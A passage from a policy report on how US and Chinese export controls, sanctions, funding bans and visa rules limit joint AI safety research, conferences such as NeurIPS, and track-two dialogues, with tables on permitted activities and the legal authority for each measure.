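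Verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, is a comparatively safe area for joint research. Both sides already know the claim, so a well-designed method can confirm it without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Problems could still arise if inspectors learned about a data centre's security, or if one side designed the tools so that it could fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of faked compliance.

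Shared written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for assessing developers' safety plans, are also well suited to joint research. They mostly record what both sides already know, though a government may try to shape a standard to favour its own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations more difficult areas for cooperation. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Rivals can also learn from evaluations how to get more out of a system. For example, researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later used the instruction in some reasoning models. Anyone trying to build a dangerous skill into a model can also use a good test of that skill to measure progress. These objections apply much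 less to tests for bias or false statements, and Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid the two harder areas. They ranked the areas by risk alone and did not compare the benefits of cooperation.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious. It recommends avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating instead on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It mainly argues that safety methods often improve AI in other ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the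 best American chips.

RAND adds that safety research might lead China's armed forces to trust their AI more and use it in weapons where it could still fail.

Both sides draw on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The United States later refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would keep safer weapons at higher readiness. These cases support sharing a safety device when doing so reveals little and the recipient will not take greater risks because of it.

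The case for cooperation rests on shared danger. Li argues in China Focus that a badly controlled system built in San Francisco can harm people in Shanghai, and vice versa, and that the two countries share more of these risks as their AI becomes equally capable. Some evidence suggests that they see the risks similarly. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the analysis dates from mid-2024 and relied heavily on an AI order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. Scientists still agree on much of the research agenda. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a statement of priorities for safety research, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese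 researchers.

RAND's warning is less persuasive when the results will be public, because excluding a Shanghai co-author then mostly just delays what Chinese developers learn from them. RAND replies to a similar point that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That may be a reason for a company to withhold a discovery, but it is a weak reason to exclude the Shanghai co-author and let an American publish the discovery alone.

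The warning applies much more strongly to an unpublished test of dangerous capabilities, which could show BAAI how to find and improve the skills the test is meant to detect. But sharing such a test could also prevent the most harm, because a developer that cannot recognise a dangerous skill in its model may release the weights openly, and neither government can then recall them.

American law sorts projects mainly by partner rather than by these considerations. The non-profit needs a licence to send BAAI even a harmless test for gender bias if it plans to keep the questions private, but it could usually send a more sensitive test to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without one. Verification research could face restrictions whichever Chinese institution is involved, because some methods for checking the use of computing power rely on details of advanced AI chips, and export rules restrict unpublished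 technology for making such chips. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the most suitable areas for cooperation, but it may be among the hardest to pursue lawfully unless the partners work entirely from public designs.

### China's own restrictions

Chinese partners must also follow China's own rules on sending data abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and later regulations, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data". The privacy law adds conditions for personal information. In 2024 regulators exempted data produced in academic cooperation from these requirements if it contains neither important data nor personal information. Test questions and model scores should normally qualify. Records of how real users misused a chatbot probably would not, and neither would a detailed account of an AI failure in a power station,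 although both are among the most useful data for safety researchers.

China's definition of "important data" gives officials a lot of discretion, so Chinese universities have the same incentive to be careful as American ones. Chinese rules from 2018 also require government-funded scientists to deposit their data with their own institution before giving it to a foreign journal.

Travel restrictions are a further obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. These reports concern prominent people in companies, and no public rule shows how far the limits extend to university scientists. The limits probably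 matter less for a joint paper, which researchers can write remotely, than for work that requires a laboratory visit.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

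Under both the Chinese draft and the American exemption for fundamental research, researchers could share published models and papers, so the joint evaluation of open models could go ahead, but sharing anything unpublished would be difficult. If BAAI wanted an American non-profit to examine the weights of a restricted model before release, it might need China's permission to send them, and the non-profit might need an American licence to send back a detailed private report. BAAI could avoid the Chinese controls by letting the non-profit query the model over the internet instead, but the non-profit would learn less than it could from the weights.

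### What the law forbids and what universities avoid

As of 5 December 2026, American law stops relatively little joint safety research. The main obstacles are the licence requirement for sending unpublished software or technology to BAAI or Zhipu, Treasury sanctions, and the funding bans at the Defense Department and NASA. The law permits nearly everything else, subject to disclosure requirements and the ordinary controls on sensitive technology.

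Universities advise their staff to avoid much more than the rules prohibit. The University of Illinois told researchers to "exercise extreme caution" about both formal and informal collaborations with institutions on the Section 1286 list, although the list restricts only Pentagon research money. The University of Kentucky told its scientists that NSF appeared to favour a broad interpretation of collaboration, and asked them to have the foreign partners in their NSF projects screened because the ban might begin on 1 October. No ban began on that date.

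Some advice goes further than the funding agency's position. R&D World reports that Northwestern University and others have told NASA-funded researchers that nobody with connections to Chinese institutions may take part in their projects, regardless of nationality. NASA replied that it had issued no new guidance and had applied the Wolf Amendment consistently since 2011.

This caution is rational for the university. NSF will hold it responsible for finding prohibited work before any grant money is spent, and a false certification could be expensive. The university loses very little by blocking a harmless interpretability paper. The harm falls on the scientists and the public, and the university has no reason to take it into account.

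A commentary by 胡 in China's official science newspaper predicts that NSF's ban will also reduce projects that involve no NSF money or no listed partner, because American institutions will become less willing to work with China at all. He is partisan, but the studies of scientists after 2018 found losses well beyond the people under investigation. AI safety research is particularly exposed because administrators may hear "AI" and "dangerous capabilities" and refuse without asking whether the results are public. A scientist who is refused should ask which rule the refusal rests on, since in the first and third cases the university could not currently name one.

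### Exemptions for safety work

None of NSF's letter, section 200.220, or the pending SIRA and SAFE bills contains an exemption for AI safety research. The nearest precedent is in technical standards, where, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations. After the Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could tell Huawei staff in standards meetings, and some stayed away. The department first allowed limited exchanges with Huawei and in 2022 extended this to other parties on the list. The permission covers less sensitive software and technology that participants share to develop a standard they intend to publish.

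American and Chinese engineers may already be able to use that exemption to write a common standard for reporting AI incidents. The exemption would not let the non-profit send its private test to BAAI, because the test is not part of a standard and the non-profit does not want to publish it.

A general exemption for anything called AI safety would be a mistake. Training a model to follow instructions is safety work and also makes the model more useful, so a developer could put much of its ordinary research under that label. Li wants Congress to ensure that research funding does not depend on avoiding Chinese collaborators, but this would protect safety research only by undoing most of the funding bans for every other field. Collaboration on non-technical subjects, which RAND prefers, would need little relief from export law, but an NSF-funded scholar who wrote about incident reporting with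 someone at Shanghai Jiao Tong would still break the planned funding ban.

A better exemption from the funding bans would depend on publication. An agency could allow joint safety research with a listed university if the partners used only public models and data, released all their results, and exchanged no money or equipment. Officials could check those conditions without deciding what counts as safety. The interpretability paper would qualify. Supporters of the ban could object that the Chinese partner would still gain experience, and that other fields would ask for exemptions too. The first objection has some force when the partners share a laboratory, but much less when they work on a downloaded model from different countries. The second is fair, because the case for this exemption applies equally to published work in ecology or pure mathematics.

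Unpublished tests need a separate arrangement because their authors want to avoid publication. The Commerce Department could license a particular test for a particular recipient, after removing techniques that would improve a model's performance and details that would help an attacker. It might start with tests for less sensitive failures, such as deception, and leave tests for biological and cyber weapons until later. The department is well placed to judge such requests because it houses both the export bureau and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). But the Defense Department also has a say in export licences, and it would have to accept that helping a listed Chinese laboratory find a dangerous flaw can make Americans safer.

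## What the rules mean for conferences and academic dialogues

Most contact between American and Chinese scientists involves no joint project. They review each other's papers, give talks and meet at private workshops. US law restricts almost none of this. The only US government list that can stop a conference from handling a paper is the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which apparently includes no leading Chinese university. Even so, conference organisers have excluded Chinese researchers, or threatened to, because they misread the government's lists.

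### Publishing and speaking under sanctions law

Presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using that power to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials." IEEPA also exempts most personal communication that transfers nothing of value, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024). An American can therefore read a sanctioned scientist's published paper and write to the scientist about it.

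The exemption is less clear for unfinished work. Americans may not provide services to a sanctioned person, and improving someone's manuscript can be a service. In an April 2004 letter to a scholarly publisher, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) concluded that ordinary peer review and copy-editing need no licence (OFAC 2004). Reviewers may point out errors, ask for more data and suggest changes, as long as the author decides how to respond. They may not rewrite the paper or effectively become its co-authors. OFAC added that export controls still apply to technical data.

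The publisher was IEEE, a large association of engineers, and it had asked about authors in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, which were under broad embargoes. China is not under one, but OFAC's conclusion also covers papers from "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", which seems to include someone on the SDN list. A senior OFAC official said the ruling was general and would apply to similar publishers, according to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*.

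OFAC took longer to accept that a sanctioned person may speak at a conference. In 2022 an American non-profit, the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, wanted to include five Lebanese political figures linked to sanctions in a meeting in Beirut. OFAC refused permission because it regarded giving them an audience as a service. The foundation sued, and OFAC reversed itself in a settlement in November 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *The Foundation for Global Political Exchange v. Department of the Treasury*.

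Morgan Lewis lists four facts about the Beirut meeting that OFAC relied on. The foundation would make no payments to the speakers or for their benefit, would not give them travel, lodging or anything else of value, and was not acting on their behalf. Nobody would give or receive specialised training. A political discussion can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a technical workshop on AI may not, because people attend partly to teach each other methods.

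Judges may yet widen the protection. Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling as possibly the first successful free-speech challenge to US sanctions law under the First Amendment. A higher court could overturn it, and in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peace-building to Kurdish and Tamil rebels.

The other lists matter much less at a conference, because they restrict exports and federal funding rather than talks or publication.

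### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most important annual meetings in AI research. A California-based foundation runs it, so US sanctions law applies even when the conference meets abroad. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

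On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS foundation published its handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. The foundation wrote that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It continued, "we are unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions." *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, preserves the original wording.

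The handbook did not name the institutions. It linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the SDN list and several milder lists. One of these covers companies that the Treasury connects with China's military industry, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade those companies' securities, but the list does not restrict reviewing their papers. Anyone who followed the link and searched for Huawei would still have found it in a sanctions database.

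The mistake spread to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), which wrongly put Huawei, SenseTime and other companies on the SDN list itself.

On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Two researchers at Tencent declined senior roles, Caixin reports. On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). CAST also stopped funding scientists to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing their work. Some scientists outside China joined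 the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review any papers, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports.

The organisers at first defended the rule, saying it was "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and that they were taking legal advice, WIRED reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. They reversed it on 27 March. Baptista reported for Reuters that the reversal came soon after CAST announced its funding decision.

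In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said it had linked to a tool that covered far more restrictions than it had to follow, and had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. This explanation is plausible, since NeurIPS gained nothing from excluding Huawei. But its first reply suggests that it had not yet noticed the error, so the protests probably prompted it to recheck. China had considerable leverage because the conference relies on Chinese researchers for reviews as well as papers. In 2025 it needed more than 20,000 reviewers.

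#### What the corrected policy still excludes

NeurIPS's current policy, on its *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes anyone on the SDN list and anyone the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with" a listed person or body. The organisers will consider papers from organisations on the milder lists. The page still mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

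The policy is probably still stricter than the law requires. The foundation describes peer review and publishing for sanctioned people as "strictly prohibited", whereas OFAC found in a 2004 letter that ordinary review and copy-editing were exempt. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* calls the question unsettled because no court has ruled on whether peer review is a forbidden service. A cautious lawyer could also point out that a conference does more for an author than a journal does, and that OFAC can fine an organisation for an unintentional breach. The foundation has little reason to test the law for a few sanctioned authors. OFAC could settle the question by confirming that the letter applies to conference papers and to people on the SDN list.

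The Wire China found in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers, despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role said that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

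The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The boycott was not complete, because the organising committee includes a researcher from Peking University. It is unclear how many Chinese authors stayed away.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

IEEE had made a similar mistake seven years earlier. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List (IEEE, 2019). Within days IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Its concern was understandable, because reviewers see manuscripts before publication, and sending unpublished technology to Huawei now required a licence.

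Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation responded much as it would in 2026. IEEE asked the government for guidance. The government clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to SCMP's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*, and IEEE lifted the restriction on Huawei employees on 2 June.

The two cases arose under different laws. IEEE misjudged export controls, and NeurIPS confused two kinds of Treasury sanctions. IEEE obtained an answer from the government that other publishers could rely on. NeurIPS corrected itself without any public statement from OFAC, so another conference with a cautious lawyer could make the same mistake.

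In both cases the organisation restricted people first and then worked out what the law required. Like universities, the organisations had more to fear from doing too little than too much. The protests worked because they came from a country that supplies a large share of the papers. Researchers from Iran have much less influence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should at least have explained whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption.

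### The Tsinghua centre on the Section 1286 list

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University studies foreign policy and security, including the military uses of AI. It is an important Chinese partner in track-two dialogues, which are talks between scholars, former officials and other experts who do not formally represent their governments. In 2019 the centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began such a dialogue on AI and national security. They later published a glossary of AI terms so that both sides would use the terms in the same way.

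The Defense Department added the centre to the Section 1286 list on 24 June 2025, as UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* records. It gave no reason and did not list the rest of Tsinghua. The choice is odd for a list meant to protect US-funded research, since a policy centre has few laboratories that could use diverted research. The department may have objected to the centre's ties to the state. The centre's fellows include Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army. But a dialogue on military AI needs people who understand Chinese military thinking and whom officials in Beijing will listen to.

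Because the centre is listed, an American university may not use Defense Department money for fundamental research with it or its employees. NSF's planned ban would apply the same restriction to NSF grants. The university may still host the centre's scholars and pay for the meeting from other funds. But if it is one of the 30 institutions that the Defense Department ordered in August to audit their foreign ties, it had to include its relationship with the centre and consider ending it.

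The CHIPS and Science Act's protection for conferences and talks also does not apply to events that the centre funds, organises or manages. An agency could therefore restrict its grant-holders from attending a workshop that the centre runs in Beijing, but could not use the same policy to restrict them from attending a conference merely because one of the centre's scholars is speaking there.

A think tank without federal research money can still invite the centre's staff, pay their fares, and publish a report with them. One that does research for the Pentagon has to keep the dialogue out of that work, and may decide not to meet a listed institution at all to avoid having to explain the meeting to the Pentagon, its largest customer.

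An individual American may attend and speak. The risk comes if she later applies for Defense Department research money, because the department's five-year check covers fellowships at the centre and papers written with its staff. The department also requires researchers to disclose all affiliations with listed institutions. Attending a two-day meeting is not normally an affiliation, but the department has not explained what counts as one.

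It is unclear whether the Brookings dialogue has met since the listing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, referred to a growing number of track-two dialogues 14 months after the listing, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), so the listing has evidently not stopped such talks in general. She also writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly and need online platforms or venues in other countries. She says participants should not have to worry that attending will make later travel harder. She has an obvious interest in the matter, but American scientists describe the same fear. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worried about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities".

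### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. The participants published a statement after each meeting. In Beijing they proposed red lines for AI, one of which was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

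The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) helped to organise the Beijing meeting a year before the Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The scientists still met in Shanghai four months after the listing, but it could have affected who came and what they were willing to discuss.

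These meetings are easy to hold lawfully because the participants mostly discuss published work and agree on a public text. An American organiser would have to be more careful if a participant wanted to demonstrate an unpublished test or if a guest were on the SDN list. The table applies to privately funded meetings.

| Activity | Guest on the SDN list | Guest from BAAI (Entity List) | Guest from the Tsinghua centre (Section 1286 list) |
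|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing published research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Giving the guest a place to speak | Probably allowed under conditions like those OFAC accepted in 2024 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Paying for travel and a hotel | Needs a Treasury licence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing a paper together for publication | Probably needs a Treasury licence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Handing over a test that will stay unpublished | Needs a Treasury licence, and perhaps an export licence | Needs an export licence | Usually allowed, unless the material needs a licence for China generally |

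### Visas

Chinese scientists who may lawfully speak at an American conference still need permission to enter the country. The main restriction is a proclamation President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, which bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for or received funding from an organization that supports military-civil fusion. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields the government considers harmless.

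The government has never published a list of the institutions covered, so applicants cannot check in advance whether their old university is one of them. What they studied there does not matter unless the field is exempt. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year.

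The proclamation does not cover the business visas that people usually use for conferences. A Beihang professor who could not spend a year in an Atlanta laboratory may therefore still be able to attend a three-day meeting there. Consular officers can still refuse her visa on other grounds, or delay it for security checks until the conference is over.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He did not define either group. About two weeks later, after trade talks with Beijing, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. These statements did not change the proclamation, which President Biden had kept. It has no end date, and there is no sign that anyone has repealed it.

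A Chinese scientist deciding whether to travel to the United States must weigh a rule with no public list of institutions, a threat of visa revocation that officials have never clearly defined, and statements from the president that contradict that threat. Fewer Chinese scientists now seem to apply to American universities. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it was very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Chinese pressure on researchers to stay at home may be part of the reason.

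Conference organisers have responded by holding meetings outside the United States. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some participants had struggled to get US visas, and in 2026 it moved its main meeting to Australia. This helps people who cannot enter the United States, but not people on the SDN list, because the NeurIPS foundation is still an American organisation.

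### The official talks on AI

While these restrictions grew, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI between their governments. The only previous round had taken place in Geneva two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Officials discussed AI alongside trade later that month. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been launched.

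Bessent wants a channel for the United States and China to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their AI models. Six days after his announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The restrictions discourage the kind of experts the talks need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel did not last, largely because generalists ran it without officials who could test advanced models or decide what to do about them, and that both capitals have the same gap today. Much of the missing knowledge is in companies and universities, whose experts can use track-two meetings to find out which proposals the other side might accept. Yet two months after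 the summit, the Defense Department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the Section 1286 list.

The two policies are legally compatible, since a government can negotiate with a rival while refusing to fund joint research with its universities. Arms-control talks with the Soviet Union took place alongside much stricter controls. In practice, if an American scientist hears that her government wants to discuss AI risks with China, but also that contact with a listed institution may harm her funding, she is likely to act on the funding warning because it affects her directly.

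The Treasury's roles conflict, because Bessent leads the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue and his department keeps the SDN list. Xiao notes that Bessent has suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, after complaints in Washington that they had copied capabilities from American models. If the Treasury put one of those companies on the SDN list, NeurIPS would refuse its papers under the present policy, and an American host would need a licence to pay for the company's safety researchers to attend a workshop.

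## Who authorised each measure

Congress wrote the disclosure law, the ban on malign talent programmes and the limit on Defense Department money for work with institutions on the Section 1286 list. Presidents, cabinet members and agency officials adopted most of the other measures under existing general powers. Congress enacted every research-security provision as part of a much larger act, so it never held a final vote on any of them alone.

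In the table, "ordinary review" means that a judge may review, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whether an agency acted within the law and gave reasons that its evidence supports. Where the table shows a vote beside a list, it is the vote on the act that authorised the list.

| Measure | Who decided | Legal basis | Recorded vote | Public comment | Route to court | Expiry or waiver |
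|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Initiative, 2018 | Attorney General | General power over federal prosecutions | None | Not required | Defendants could contest their own charges | Justice Department ended it in February 2022 |
| NSPM-33, 2021 | President | The Constitution and laws in general | None | Not required; agencies took comments on the common forms | Ordinary review of what agencies do under it | No end date |
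| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Congress | The act itself | Senate 64–33, House 243–187 | Does not apply | Constitutional challenge; ordinary review of agency penalties | Mostly permanent; Confucius Institute clause ends in August 2027 |
| Section 1286 list | Defense Department | Defence act for 2019, as amended | House 359–54, Senate 87–10 | Not required | Probably ordinary review | Yearly update; no published way off the list |
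| Entity List | Committee led by the Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act, part of the defence act for 2019 | House 359–54, Senate 87–10 | Exempt | Only for constitutional claims or a clear excess of power | No end date; licences; removal by unanimous vote |
| Section 215 ban | Congress | Defence act for 2026 | House 312–112, Senate 77–20 | Does not apply | Constitutional challenge | Covers fiscal 2026 money; waivers for single grants |
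| Defense Department's wider ban, 2026 | Defense Department | Its own memoranda, NSPM-33 and its general power to award grants | None | Not required | Ordinary review | No end date; no stated waiver for the twelve extra lists |
| NSF letter 26-022 | NSF | General power to set grant terms | None | Taken on the draft guide | Ordinary review | Not yet in force |
| White House grants rule | OMB and 41 agencies | Mainly a 1990 law on financial management | None | Taken on the draft rule | Ordinary review once final | Frozen through 11 December; agency heads could make exceptions |

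Congress usually lets officials decide which entities to put on a list. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026) describes one exception, section 1263 of the defence act for 2026, which added entities to the 1260H list.

### Orders that later became law

Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative under his existing authority to direct federal prosecutors, so he did not need a statute. Because no statute had created the initiative, Matthew Olsen could end it with a speech. A 2024 House bill would have established a successor by statute, but the Senate did not act on it.

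In The White House's *NSPM-33* (2021), President Trump cited no particular statute, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". But Congress had already told the White House, in the defence act for 2020, to form a working group on foreign interference in research, and according to AAU, that group's work led to the memorandum. Congress also passed the disclosure duty two weeks before Trump signed NSPM-33.

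Congress put more of the policy into law in 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act, including the ban on malign talent programmes and the training requirement. Public debate over the act was mostly about subsidies for semiconductor factories, so the votes are weak evidence of support for these clauses.

The duty to run a university research-security programme still depends largely on a presidential order, NSPM-33. The White House science office cited section 4(g) of the order and the training clause of the CHIPS and Science Act in its guidelines for these programmes (OSTP, 2024). If a president revoked NSPM-33, the training and disclosure duties would remain, but the rules on cybersecurity and travel would probably lose their main legal basis.

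### Section 215 and the Defense Department's wider ban

In its defence bill for fiscal 2024, the House first tried to restrict Pentagon funding for joint research with certain Chinese bodies. AAU's *FY24 NDAA Research Security Provisions* marks that clause "Not adopted". A year later, Congress passed a version that covered only bodies on the Section 1286 list and allowed waivers, as section 238 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 (AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024)). The House approved that act 281–140 and the Senate 85–14.

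Section 215 extended the ban to fiscal 2026. The association of American veterinary colleges, which represents some of the institutions the ban would bind, asked the negotiators to include the extension (AAVMC, 2025).

In its March matrix, the Department of War (2026) restated section 215 under the heading "Actions prohibited by law". It listed its own ban separately and attributed it to two department memoranda, from December 2022 and January 2026.

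| | Section 215, as the department restates it | The department's own ban |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the award | "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research" with a listed institution | "if the purpose is to conduct fundamental research" with a listed organisation |
| Partners | Institutions on the Section 1286 list | Organisations on any of thirteen lists |
| Equipment | Not mentioned | No research "using equipment from" a listed organisation |
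| Money | Funds for fiscal 2026 | Department funds, with no year given |
| Waiver | An assistant secretary may waive the limit for one grant or contract if national security requires it | None stated |

The two versions are deliberately worded almost identically. The substantive differences are in the partners, equipment and dates. The department reads the phrase in section 215 to mean joint research that the applicant identifies in the proposal.

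The 2025 matrix referred to only four lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. When the Department of War announced the January memorandum, it mentioned a funding ban for just one, the 1260H list. The full thirteen appeared in the March matrix, which also reduced how far back reviewers look at an applicant's foreign ties from ten years to five.

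Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List* tells researchers that the equipment clause covers machines they already own as well as new purchases. Congress did not put this clause in section 215, but in the introduction to its July list, the Department of War later described the equipment ban as part of the prohibition that took effect in fiscal 2026. A university lawyer who read only that document would reasonably conclude that Congress had banned the equipment.

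If the assistant secretary waives section 215 so that an American university can work with Fudan, the department's own wider ban would still rule out the project, because it also includes the Section 1286 list. Officials would have to set that policy aside too. They can presumably do so, since they wrote it, but they have published no procedure.

Fiscal 2026 has ended, but Section 215 still covers money from that year that the department has not yet spent. Unless Congress extends Section 215, the department's own policy appears to be the only general ban on using fiscal 2027 money for such work. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the limit again and write the department's research-security programme into law, according to the section titles on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.

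#### Whether the department had the power

Section 215 limits spending, and nothing in the department's restatement forbids the department from setting stricter limits. Because the department has broad discretion over which research it funds, it can argue that Congress set a minimum restriction and left any further restrictions to officials.

A university could reply that Congress chose one list, added a waiver and renewed the arrangement for one year, and that the department replaced this arrangement with one Congress did not pass. It could also point to section 10632 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which protects open and reciprocal research projects unless an institution or programme on the Section 1286 list is behind them. That exception does not cover an institution that appears only on one of the other twelve lists.

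The department's best answer is that section 10632 limits only the talent-programme policies that agencies adopt under it, and that the list ban has a separate basis. This would probably make a challenge difficult, though the department cites section 10632 elsewhere in the same matrix.

### Why officials seldom have to invite comments

A federal agency normally makes a binding rule by "notice and comment". It publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone, and responds to the important objections when it issues the final text. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this process, along with matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts".

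The exemption for grants covers most of the funding bans, so the Defense Department could issue its risk matrix without first consulting universities. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* gives the date of issue as 9 March and the deadline for the department's offices to apply the matrix as 8 May.

Congress exempted the Entity List separately, in the Export Control Reform Act. Without that exemption, a company could learn from a Commerce Department draft that it might be listed, and stock up on American equipment before the licence requirement began. Officials might also have to reveal intelligence to answer comments.

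The stockpiling argument is much weaker for the Section 1286 list, which restricts research money rather than goods. Comments could have helped there, because anyone familiar with Chinese universities would probably have noticed that the department had confused two institutions in Xi'an.

NSF took comments on its draft guide even though the exemption for grants seems to cover its ban. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to consult the public before they collect information such as new certifications. Scientists could object before the ban began, but only after NSF had announced its plan. NSF published the letter a week before its chief of staff, Rebecca Keiser, was due to appear at a hearing chaired by John Moolenaar, according to 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*.

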